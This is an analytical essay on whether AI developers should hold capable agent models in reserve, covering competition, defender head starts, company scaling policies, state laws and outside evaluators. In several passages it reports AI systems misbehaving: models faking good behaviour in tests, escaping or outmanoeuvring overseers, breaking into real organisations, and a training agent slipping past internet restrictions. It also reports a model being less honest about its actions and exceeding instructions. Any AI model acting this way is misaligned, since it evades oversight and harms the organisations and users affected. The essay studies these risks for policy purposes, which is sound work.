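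The percentages are invented, but the two costs depend on different things. A secure lead removes the $3 billion cost and leaves the $1 billion cost. A shortage of computing power would shrink the $1 billion cost, because the hardware would be earning money from other models anyway. Anthropic seems to have been in roughly this position in April. According to Understanding AI, its policy at the time was to delay a highly capable model that no competitor had matched until it had a strong argument for releasing it or had lost the lead.

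Even if a company had no competitors, its investors would still want a return. They have paid for chips and training runs expecting future sales, and without competitors the company could charge more for its agents, so each month of waiting would lose more revenue. Investors might accept a longer wait if they were sure that nobody else could take the market, but they would still want the agents released eventually.

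Customers would also still want agents. Gwern's economic argument applies to companies that buy AI as well as those that sell it. A bank or software company that could hand whole jobs to an agent would have an advantage over one that had to approve every step, so each would press the only supplier for access. If the developer had a lead, customers couldn't threaten to buy elsewhere, but they would be willing to pay just as much. A lead also wouldn't reduce demand from the developer's own staff, who want the model for their research.

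Governments' motives are more mixed. Much of the enthusiasm for rapid release among US officials comes from fear of China, and it would weaken if American companies were securely ahead. Officials would still want to use strong models for defence and economic growth. They would also still have their main reason for caution, which is that criminals could misuse a hacking model even if only one company had built one. The damage might be greater in that case, because defenders would have had no similar model to find the flaws first.

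A large lead could also create a new pressure to release. When several companies have similar models, a developer that holds back deprives the public of little, because people can buy agents from someone else. If only one company had the capability, its decision would determine whether anyone could use it. Some of the growth that Sytsma attributes to a whole society's choice would then depend on a single firm, which would have to justify holding back to everyone who expected to benefit.

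## What a leader gains and loses by waiting

A developer with a long lead has time to wait, but waiting is only worthwhile if something improves in the meantime. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but is writing in a personal capacity, argues for "capability restraint", or slowing AI development so that safety research can keep up. If developers build each generation of AI before they know how to control it, they may eventually build one that kills or disempowers everyone.

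Carlsmith mostly writes about not building such systems yet, whereas a developer with a reserve has already built one. Both policies gain time, but they use up a lead at different speeds and leave different dangers in place.

### Using the time

Carlsmith wants the time spent studying actual AI systems, and a stored agent suits this well. With no launch date to meet, researchers can rerun the same model under changed conditions, as Anthropic did after its hacking incidents.

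Carlsmith also puts much of his hope in automated safety research, in which AI systems do the work themselves, because human researchers are too scarce and too slow. Using the stored model for this would end the reserve, because the safety team would be relying on the model's work. A strict reserve only lets researchers study the model, so it rules out one of the uses of the time that Carlsmith values most.

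Carlsmith judges how long a delay is worth by comparing the danger it removes with the danger of waiting. About 60 million of the world's eight billion people die each year, or 0.75%, and he assumes a further 0.1% yearly chance of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI. Even assuming that a safe superintelligence would end both dangers, another year of delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and one percentage point. He thinks the first few years would easily achieve this, because researchers would make the easiest improvements first.

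This calculation assumes that every developer waits. If one developer waits while a rival builds a similar system, the danger arises anyway, and the extra year of research helps only if the rival adopts the results.

A reserve can also protect a developer against a rival that deploys first. If training a strong agent takes six months, a developer that hasn't started will be six months behind when the rival's agent goes on sale. A developer with a finished model can respond much faster, so it has less reason to launch early as a precaution.

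The insurance loses value as the technology improves. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports Mozilla's estimate that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, after 11 months in storage, the best model would handle tasks only a quarter as long as the newest models could. To stay insured, the developer has to keep training replacements that it doesn't intend to use.

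### Why one developer's restraint falls short

Carlsmith describes two ways for a developer to hold back alone. It can "burn a lead" by using its head start for safety work without falling behind. Or it can drop out of the race and accept that others will overtake it, perhaps because it thinks the danger is too great or hopes to reduce the pressure on everyone else. A developer that drops out can still do safety research and share it.

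Neither choice requires an agreement with anyone. Restraint by a single developer also avoids one of Carlsmith's main worries about collective restraint, that whoever enforces it could end up with too much power.

A developer that uses its lead to slow down and work on safety can do so only until its competitors catch up. If every developer races to build a lead that it can later use for safety work, nobody's lead is likely to be long. A developer that drops out of the race removes only its own contribution to the danger. Carlsmith therefore thinks restraint by one actor can easily be inadequate, and he is more hopeful about national regulation that binds all the companies in a country.

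Keeping a reserve uses up a developer's lead, but the developer can resume almost immediately. This reduces what the developer loses by waiting, and it also makes it easier to stop waiting when a rival appears or the management changes.

### A head start for defenders

Waiting can also help people outside the company. If a model is good at finding software flaws, defenders who get it first can fix those flaws before attackers have a comparable model. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz et al., 2026) reports that Mozilla used early access to Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox, roughly ten times as many as with Claude Opus 4.6.

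Landolt and colleagues built a mathematical model to work out how long such a head start should last. It is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a policy and the others respond. An AI developer chooses a window of W weeks during which only defenders have its new AI model. With W = 0, everyone gets it at the same time. The developer can also choose an embargo, which keeps the AI model from both defenders and attackers for the whole 48 weeks of the game.

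Defenders and attackers then race over one or more software flaws, and each side takes one action a week. Defenders have to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and users take about nine weeks to install it. Attackers only have to find the flaw and write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break in. Once a patch ships, they can also work backwards from it. Each attempt at a step succeeds with probability κ, which depends on that side's AI model, so a step takes 1/κ weeks on average. The exception is shipping, which always takes one week.

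For Mythos Preview, the estimated weekly chances are 31% for finding a flaw, 26% for writing an exploit, 31% for writing a patch and 37% for testing it. For Opus 4.6, they are 22%, 14%, 24% and 29%. Adding up the average times for a single flaw gives a simplified picture of each policy:

| Who gets Mythos Preview | Attackers have an exploit after | Defenders ship a patch after | Who is ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
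| Everyone | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks | Attackers, by 3.1 weeks |
| Defenders only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks | Defenders, by 1.5 weeks |
| Nobody | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks | Attackers, by 1.5 weeks |

Releasing Mythos Preview publicly helps attackers more than defenders, partly because the model improved most at writing exploits. Giving it only to defenders gives them the advantage. An embargo leaves attackers slightly ahead, as they were before.

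The full game also allows for slow installation, exploits that attackers derive from patches, and each side's best response to the other. The developer's payoff is:

U = u − c × ℓ

Here u is the defenders' welfare, which falls as attackers do more damage, c is the developer's loss per week of delay, and ℓ is the number of weeks attackers go without the new AI model. One unit equals the damage from a week's attack on an unpatched flaw. With two flaws and c = 0.05, the best window is 24 weeks. Compared with public release, it raises welfare by 3.48 and lowers the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27. The developer loses 24 × 0.05 = 1.2 from the delay, which leaves a net gain of 2.28. A 48-week embargo loses the developer 48 × 0.05 = 2.4 and never gives defenders an advantage.

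The ranking of the policies is more reliable than the number of weeks. When Landolt and colleagues varied the success rates at random, releasing to defenders first was best in 80% to 95% of trials, depending on which pair of successive AI models they compared. But with one flaw instead of two, the best window for Mythos Preview shrinks from 24 weeks to 12. The success rates are also educated guesses. Five copies of GPT-5.1, each playing a different kind of security expert, estimated them from test results. The researchers also couldn't measure the cost of delay, so they chose a value at which it is worth waiting, but not indefinitely. If the cost were high enough, the developer should release immediately.

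The result is discouraging for a capability that nobody may use. The embargo in this game holds the AI model in reserve, which doesn't help defenders because they benefit only if somebody uses the model to repair software. The head start is therefore a reason for limited release.

A developer could reply that the game leaves out the reasons for keeping a reserve. In the game, the AI model never misbehaves, no rival develops a similar one, and nobody uses the delay for safety research. These omissions matter if the developer mainly fears what the agent itself might do, but much less if it mainly fears criminals, because it can then give the model to trusted defenders and monitor how they use it.

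If thieves took the stored weights while defenders were still using Opus 4.6, attackers would have the head start. The average times would be 7.1 weeks for attackers and 13.2 for defenders. This lead of about six weeks is twice the lead attackers would have after a public release, so a reserve that leaks is worse for defenders than no reserve.

Even a successful limited release may protect users less than the game suggests, because attackers in the game can't learn from a patch until it ships. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM 5.3, whose weights anyone can download, built working exploits from Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped.

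### The case against a large internal–public gap

*Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay on the AI Futures Notes blog, argues that a company shouldn't delay public release unless it also slows development and internal use. The essay appeared about four months after Anthropic gave its staff Mythos Preview.

The argument starts with a scenario in which a company uses its best model internally to build a more capable successor, which then helps to build the next one. At some point, a successor may be able to take over the world if the company releases it. Caution at public release may come too late, because the internal model helped to determine the successor's goals. If that model was misaligned, or served only a few people, the decisive mistake happened inside the company months before the release.

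The essay adds that stopping may be impossible by the time of release. A sufficiently capable AI could fake good behaviour in tests or outmanoeuvre the people who oppose its release. Competitors would be pushing the company to launch, and the AI might escape or somebody might steal it. A policy focused on the final release would come too late.

The delay also does harm. While the best models stay inside a few companies, the public and most of the government can't see how fast AI is improving and have less time to prepare. Those companies gain power over everyone else. Outside researchers lack the best tools for safety work, and people can't use the models to understand events or coordinate their response. A limited release provides some of the benefits of a public one, but the author thinks it misses most of them. The author even suggests that companies should publicly release models that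 are nearly able to automate AI research *before* using them for research.

The author takes two objections seriously, the first of which is misuse. Delaying release probably reduces the danger from criminals and terrorists for some weeks or months. Over one to five years the effect is less clear, because gradual release shows people what can go wrong and lets more of them build defences. A company could try to keep its public models permanently behind its internal ones, so that defenders always had the advantage. The author thinks this is possible, but expensive and hard to sustain. If public models ever jumped forward, society would be less prepared than if it had adapted gradually.

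The author thinks that speeding up rivals is plausibly the biggest drawback of public release. Other developers could use a released model for their own research or train their models on its outputs. Dangerous AI would then arrive sooner, and the leader would have less time to spend on safety. The author still guesses that the benefits of release are greater. Anthropic, the author notes, has begun trying to block the use of its models for frontier AI research. The essay is openly tentative, and the author concedes that delaying public release might be a useful first step towards delaying internal use.

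The first part of this argument is a strong objection to an internal-only policy but a weak one to a reserve, because a model that nobody uses can't shape its successor. The rest applies to a reserve at least as strongly. Outsiders learn nothing from a model in storage, and unlike an internal-only policy, a reserve denies the benefits to everyone. If the developer releases the model after a long wait, the public faces a sudden jump in capability.

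The gap between internal and public models also depends on whether the developer keeps training. If it stores one model and stops, the gap shrinks as public models improve. If it keeps training and storing stronger models, the gap can widen indefinitely, even though nobody is using them. The developer could reduce the harm by publishing test results, which would at least show people how fast AI was improving.

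The essay may have understated the risk from the models themselves. It argued that Anthropic should have released Mythos Preview soon after training, because models of that level posed little risk of a global catastrophe. Soon afterwards, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations during tests. No catastrophe followed, so the essay's judgement may still be right, but the incidents showed some reason for caution about such models.

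### How quickly a lead runs out

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the easiest rivals to measure. Epoch AI, a research group, compares open and closed models on an index that combines many tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the two on hacking. Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who works on language models, calculates how many days earlier a closed model reached the same score as an open one, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*.

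| What the estimate covers | How far open-weight models are behind | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General capability, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| General capability, 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka, in HeadTopics |
| Length of tasks, September 2026 | 4.4 months | Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware |
| Hacking, recent open models | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

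Mozilla's estimate comes closest to measuring agentic capability because it uses METR's time horizons. Mozilla promotes open models, which could bias its estimate, but its figure agrees with Epoch AI's. The lead may be longer than these estimates suggest. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests whose questions are secret. Developers may have tuned open models to the public questions, deliberately or not.

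Suppose a developer finishes a strong hacking model on 1 January and gives it only to defenders for 168 days, the window that Landolt and colleagues calculated, which ends on 18 June. If open-weight models are 4.4 months (about 134 days) behind, attackers can download an equally good model on 15 May. For the last 34 days, the delay still hurts the developer but no longer gives defenders an advantage. If the lag is 93 days, Raschka's figure, the advantage ends on 4 April and the last 75 days are wasted. With Epoch AI's estimate of the lag in hacking, the advantage lasts until July, so the whole window is useful.

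If the developer instead keeps the model in strict reserve, defenders have nothing to use until 15 May, when they and attackers both get an equally capable open model. For software security, the reserve achieves only a 134-day delay and gives defenders no head start, though safety researchers may have used the time well.

A four-month lead over open models gives society little time to adapt, but Mozilla fixed hundreds of flaws while it had early access to Mythos Preview. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* therefore went too far in June when it concluded that open models had made the argument over withholding Mythos Preview pointless. The trend does favour the sceptics, however. AISI measured a gap of six to ten months in hacking through most of 2025, so a developer now gains less time by waiting.

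All these estimates compare open models with closed ones that customers can already use. A withheld model may be further ahead, and its lead may last longer because outsiders can't learn from it. But the leader's closest rivals are other companies with closed models, and OpenAI had a model similar to Mythos Preview ready within three months of Anthropic's announcement. A developer can therefore lose its lead over its main competitor long before open-weight models catch up.

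Rivals can catch up faster if they can train on the leader's outputs. Mint's *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* mentions American complaints that Chinese developers do this. Storing a model prevents it, but a limited release makes it possible again, since each partner, or anyone who breaks into a partner's account, can collect outputs. But withholding a model can help rivals by sending them customers. Mint reports that uncertainty over access to American models was encouraging buyers to adopt Chinese ones.

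A rival that steals a model's weights gains the finished capability at once, without paying to train it. A stored model should be easier to protect than one in use, because the developer can encrypt it and disconnect it from other systems. *Beware delaying public deployment* suggests that a model too dangerous to use might also be too dangerous to train, partly because it could still be stolen.

How quickly the leader falls behind also depends on whether it keeps training. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate that improved methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If the leader stops training, a rival with half its computing power would catch up in about eight months. A rival with a tenth would need about 27 months (log₂(10), or about 3.3, halvings), and one with a hundredth would need about 53. Carlsmith warns that a pause could slow this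 progress and that automated research could speed it up.

A leader that keeps training but doesn't use its models loses its lead more slowly than one that stops training. In the earlier illustration, a new generation takes 4.8 months with help from the previous model and six months without it. If the leader starts one generation ahead, a rival that uses its own models gains 1/4.8 − 1/6, or about 0.042, of a generation each month and draws level after 24 months. If the leader stopped training, the rival would draw level in 4.8 months.

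Continued training preserves the developer's lead but adds to a stockpile of models that the public knows little about. Stopping limits the stockpile, but the developer may lose its lead within months.

### How rivals read a model they cannot inspect

Carlsmith thinks competition in AI may be less hopeless than the prisoner's dilemma people often compare it to, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In his example, two countries could each build superintelligence. The chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds it first, 60% if your competitor does, and 10% if both go slowly. Rushing therefore lowers the risk from 60% to 50% if the competitor is rushing, but raises it from 10% to 50% if the competitor is holding back.

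Each side's best choice therefore depends on what it believes about the other. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all keep to the plan. Both sides can hold back, but only if each expects the other to do so. Some players may still prefer to race because they don't believe in the danger.

A hidden model makes this expectation harder to maintain. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two firms that each choose how fast to develop AI, from a speed of 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, somewhere in between. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety, there is a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. Until then, firm i earns:

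πᵢ = exp(αAᵢ − βAⱼ)

Aᵢ is the firm's own capability and Aⱼ is its rival's. α measures how much a firm gains from its own progress, and β how much it loses from its rival's. Both firms race if disaster is unlikely enough, but if it is likely enough, they can advance only as fast as safety does, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. At probabilities in between, both outcomes are stable, and which one occurs depends on the firms' expectations.

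Now suppose that a firm deploys a new capability after a delay of L, and that the capability is hidden, earns no money and creates no risk until then. If its rival advances only as fast as safety work does, the firm can race in secret and gain a lead of (1 − g) × L before the rival notices. The rival can then race too, but it can't undo the lead.

With α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5, a discount rate of 3 and a constant disaster rate of 0.9 for firms ahead of safety, pacing is worth 0.400 to each firm. Secret racing is worth 0.345 if the rival notices immediately, so neither firm tries it. As the rival's delay in noticing, L, grows, the value of secret racing rises towards 0.417. It passes 0.400 when L is about 0.61, and beyond that point pacing breaks down, even though the danger and the firms' aims haven't changed. The units of time are arbitrary, so 0.61 can't be converted into months.

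Fudenberg and Koh model late deployment, not a reserve that is never deployed. Such a reserve earns no profit, and in their framework it creates no risk. But rivals can't distinguish it from a product that the developer plans to launch next month. If they expect a launch, they will respond to the hidden capability much as they would to a secret race, so the developer may get little credit for its restraint. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit by committing to reveal their internal progress before deployment.

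Suspicion between states could have worse results. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how adversaries of the United States might respond if it seemed likely to develop extremely powerful AI well before them. The adversaries might fear for their survival and attack first, or develop AI more recklessly to keep up. The United States may be unable to achieve such dominance, but the fear of it could be enough to provoke either response. Researchers disagree sharply about how likely a preventive war is.

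A company that kept its model unused might still raise these fears. Patell and Guest point to Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which Chinese military researchers treated as a sign of American state power. A foreign government might see a company's unused model the same way, particularly since Washington had already shown that it could control who used a finished model.

Promises not to use the capability are hard to believe. The consequences that deter a leader from breaking its promise today may no longer deter it once it has overwhelming power. The people in charge, or their aims, may also change. A government with aggressive plans would have every reason to make the same promise while it waited. A company's promise has similar weaknesses, since new managers could decide to use the stored model, or a government could order the company to use it.

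Patell and Guest are more hopeful about realistic cases, in which adversaries don't know whether AI can provide such dominance or whether the United States would abuse it. Adversaries might then need only modest reassurance to decide against an attack. But to be fully confident, they would have to know that the systems they had heard of were harmless and that no others existed. An undisclosed reserve is the kind of system they would worry about. If its owner disclosed it, rivals would no longer have to guess whether the capability existed, but they would know that the owner could start using it within days.

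## What would make holding back credible

A company can truthfully call a model undeployed while its staff run it all day, so rivals and governments learn very little from a bare promise to hold back. A credible commitment needs more precise terms and someone outside the company who can check whether the developer is keeping to them.

### What a commitment has to cover

A model is in reserve only while it is in storage or under test, and a developer can take it out of reserve in several ways, most obviously by using it internally. A ban on internal use has to apply to everyone who might rely on the model's work, including the safety team. It also has to cover any training data the model generates, because distillation would transfer much of its skill to another model.

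Tests also need limits, because testing can turn into internal deployment. The commitment should specify where the tests run, what the model can access from there, and what testers may do with the results.

Further training is easier to overlook. Less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI cancelled the release of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the new model was less honest about what it had done and more likely to exceed its instructions. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI still hoped to apply more RL to the same base model and build later GPT-6 models from it. A base model is the text predictor that developers start from when they apply RL, so OpenAI was not necessarily reusing the agent that had failed its tests. But a developer could just as easily continue training the finished agent.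 A promise that covers only one named model means little if the developer can train that model a bit further and use the result under a new name.

The commitment also has to cover the model's weights. If one executive can order them decrypted, the developer will hold back only as long as that executive wants to. Outsiders would need to know how many copies exist, who can decrypt them and whose approval that takes.

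Finally, few developers would promise never to use a model, so the commitment should state what evidence would be enough to end it, who judges that evidence, and whether a rival's launch would also end it.

### Company policies

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards at each higher level. If a model was too dangerous for the existing safeguards, Anthropic would not release it until better ones were ready, and would pause training if necessary. Anthropic also promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", so that it would have the next set of rules before it needed them.

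In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had not kept its 2023 promise to define ASL-4. Anthropic said that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the current one gave capability thresholds for ASL-4. But those thresholds lacked the detailed warning-sign tests in the original promise, and the main list of changes on Anthropic's website did not mention that the company had dropped that promise.

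The February 2026 revision, which weakened the commitment to pause, mattered more for holding a model in reserve. Under the original policy, the length of a delay depended on Anthropic's safeguards. By April, a competitor could also end the delay by matching the withheld model. For Claude Mythos Preview, that might have taken about three months. The policy also let Anthropic's staff use the model during the delay.

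OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to reduce the risks of a model with "High" capability before deploying it. For a model that reaches "Critical" capability, the framework also requires safeguards "during development, irrespective of deployment plans".

Astra was the first model to trigger this rule. OpenAI paused all work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model that involved tools (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Staff who receive an alert about a likely serious violation are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026). In mid-August, many of the paused jobs were still waiting for secure environments.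 OpenAI released Astra two days after confirming that it was Critical.

The Critical rule therefore required safeguards but did not require OpenAI to leave the model unused. It affected training, testing and internal use, which is more than most company rules do, and it caused real delay. But OpenAI itself decided when it had met its conditions. An internal group of leaders makes recommendations, senior management can accept or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

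OpenAI can also change the rule. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023. A rival can't count on the present version lasting until it requires OpenAI to give something up, even though there are good reasons to update a rule that nobody had ever had to apply.

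OpenAI has already made some sacrifices. In September it paused training and testing of its most capable models after a series of security incidents, according to *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (凤凰网, 2026). In one, an agent in training got through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and used a public chatbot service, which exposed users' images. The pause is good evidence that OpenAI will stop when something has gone wrong, but a reserve would require it to hold back a model that was behaving well.

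Google DeepMind said in September 2025 that it would extend its safety reviews from external launches to large-scale internal deployments of models with advanced AI-research skills. Such a review can delay internal use, but it can also end in approval.

The company rule closest to a reserve is Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve future models. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, announced the rule on 30 November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. He recommended 60 to 90 days for the industry and said Anthropic might lengthen its own wait. The company had also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. Amodei said no incident prompted that delay.

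The effect of a waiting period depends on how much the new model would have helped. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If AI exactly doubles the pace, researchers without it do half as much each day, so a 14-day wait sets them back seven days, and a wait of 60 to 90 days sets them back 30 to 45. The actual delay would be shorter, because the staff could keep using the previous model. Anthropic's rule is a mild restriction, but it limits what the company's own researchers may do with a finished model, which very few rules do.

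### What the law requires

Public release still triggers most of the detailed legal duties. The table follows Kwon and Casper, who analysed the laws as they stood in January 2026.

| Law | Duties that begin at release | Duties that reach internal use | What regulators receive about internal models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53, signed September 2025 | A public transparency report | A published safety framework that covers internal use, and a review of risk assessments before "extensive" internal use | Confidential summaries every quarter, and reports of critical incidents within 15 days |
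| New York's RAISE Act, signed December 2025 | A public transparency report | Nearly the same as in California | Confidential summaries every quarter, and reports of critical incidents within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice, in effect for general-purpose models since August 2025 | A detailed report on the model | Risk assessment throughout the life of any model the Act covers | A high-level safety framework, and reports of serious incidents |

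Both American states define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a limited release to partner companies would probably count as deployment, but use by the developer's own staff would not. The separate duties on internal use apply only to large developers.

Neither state defines "extensive" internal use. A company could argue that 50 engineers trying out a model for a month are still experimenting. Kwon and Casper point out that a model can pass gradually from experiment to daily reliance, with no single moment at which anyone decides to deploy it. The developer also decides which changes to a model are large enough to require new disclosures between quarterly reports.

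Regulators can do little to check what they receive. The summaries need not include test data or records of use, and neither law sets up independent verification. New York makes large developers register every two years, so officials know which companies to watch but not which models they have. California protects employees who report dangers, but mainly those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who saw colleagues using a supposedly idle model might not qualify.

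The EU's position is less certain. The Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but exempts those built solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think the exemption would not cover speeding up commercial AI development. The Act's rules apply to an underlying model once a company places it on the market, which, according to a note in the preamble, includes the maker building it into a system in service. A model that staff use as an agent would probably meet this condition, but a stored model that nobody has built into a system would not.

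So the laws have the fewest provisions for the models that are hardest for outsiders to see. This makes some sense, since an unused model can do little harm unless someone steals it. But it also means that a developer that really is holding capability in reserve has no legal occasion to declare it, and no official could confirm the claim if it did. The proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would give officials much deeper access, including to model weights on request, but they would first have to know which company to ask.

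Companies can also comply without revealing much about what they do. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its own scaling policy. He doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't easily game.

### Disclosure and outside evaluators

The risk reports on internal use that IAPS proposes would give outsiders far more information about internal-only models than they get now. Developers usually disclose internal use only when they release a model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, has a section on internal deployment, but OpenAI published it on the day customers got the model. The IAPS rule would still take effect only when internal use begins. A developer holding a model in reserve would have to report that the model exists and that nobody uses it,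 and then update the report if that changed.

*Beware delaying public deployment* proposes a stricter rule, that companies release such models before using them for AI research. A developer with a true reserve could easily comply, because it does no research with the model. The public could see whether a company had released the model, but not whether it had started its research early. Anthropic's waiting period addresses the same worry with a fixed delay and doesn't require a release.

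Someone therefore has to look inside the company. In September, Amodei (2026) made this the first step of a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Each leading developer would give a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of access as employees. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. In the third, their governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

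Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Altman said OpenAI would admit evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, also endorsed the plan. But he thought research was unlikely to slow, and suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead. Companies could do this and still use all of those capabilities internally.

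METR's finding about the pace of Anthropic's research suggests that evaluators can learn things about internal use that outsiders previously could only guess at. But Mowshowitz reports that companies have not given evaluators everything an employee would see, partly to protect trade secrets. Companies can also narrow an investigation, as OpenAI did when it asked METR to look only at a single week in its inquiry into the Hugging Face intrusion. An evaluator who saw only some of a company's computers could not confirm that a model was idle.

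In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei argued for making evaluators a legal requirement. He wants legislation to include risk assessments, testing and auditing, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace the most advanced models. He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would find out if that belief were wrong. Without a stated test, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic has reached the point at which it promised to stop.

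Critics also question Amodei's motives. When he called for mandatory testing in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that opponents would accuse Anthropic of protecting its dominance or using fear as marketing. The September essay came out as the company prepared to sell shares, and Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* lists a pre-offering marketing ploy as one common interpretation. The November measures fit that explanation less well, because Anthropic announced them 11 days after its shares began trading, and delaying its next model could cost it sales. They might still suit a company that is ahead, since a shared limit on the pace of development would slow its rivals too. Amodei's motives matter less if an evaluator can check the promise, which is a good argument for having evaluators.

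Limits that bind several companies need government involvement, because some agreements between competitors raise legal problems. According to Alberto, Donald Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Amodei writes that a later White House accord with the industry supported steps similar to using the evaluators in his plan. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* discusses a letter in which 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing AI. They wrote that these tools do not yet exist, and they did not ask anyone to slow down now.

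### A common limit on training

In a 22 November post called "Perplexity and Intelligence", Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far they train their models, and not cross them until they have better ways to understand and monitor AI. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

To calculate it, a developer gives the model text it has not seen before and records the probability p that the model assigned to each token that actually came next. Log-perplexity, L, is the average of −ln p over all N tokens:

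L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

A lower L means better predictions, and e⁻ᴸ is the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model assigns to the correct token. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* describes the abilities that OpenAI observed at different values of L. The percentages below assume that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI observed |
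| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation (GPT-3.5) |
| 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning (GPT-4) |
| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Not yet known |

Nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which value, and Pachocki admits that OpenAI may not be testing for the next ones. He expects that as soon as 2027, AI will help produce a rush of improvements in the first stage of training, faster than monitoring can improve. He therefore wants developers to agree on a stopping point before they reach it.

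The proposal lacks the parts that would make it enforceable. Pachocki gives one example of a sufficient advance, a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. But according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), he doesn't specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it. Developers also split text into tokens differently and use different test texts, so their perplexity scores are hard to compare. OpenAI's figures come from its internal code, which outsiders cannot test.

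Perplexity is an especially poor guide to agentic capability because it measures the base model, before RL trains it to complete long tasks. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from training after the base model stage, including the shift to reasoning models. A limit on perplexity alone would have let OpenAI develop its agents without interruption. Pachocki does mention "other measurements", and a limit on agents would need one such as METR's time horizon.

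Unlike a reserve, a training limit keeps developers from making the more capable model at all. On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed a related measure, a movable cap on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Companies would also have to show adequate safeguards as their models crossed capability thresholds. According to 凤凰网, they did not mention government involvement or say how anyone would enforce the cap. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, and it could settle some of these details.

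### Unreleased or unused

Customers, journalists and rivals quickly notice when a company releases a model, but outsiders have no comparable way to tell when its own staff start using one. Most of these instruments can therefore show only that a model is unreleased.

| Instrument | What it restricts or requires | What an outsider could learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's policy since February 2026 | Delay in some cases, while Anthropic leads | That the model is unreleased |
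| OpenAI's Critical rule | Safeguards during training, testing, internal use and release | That the model is unreleased, and which safeguards OpenAI describes |
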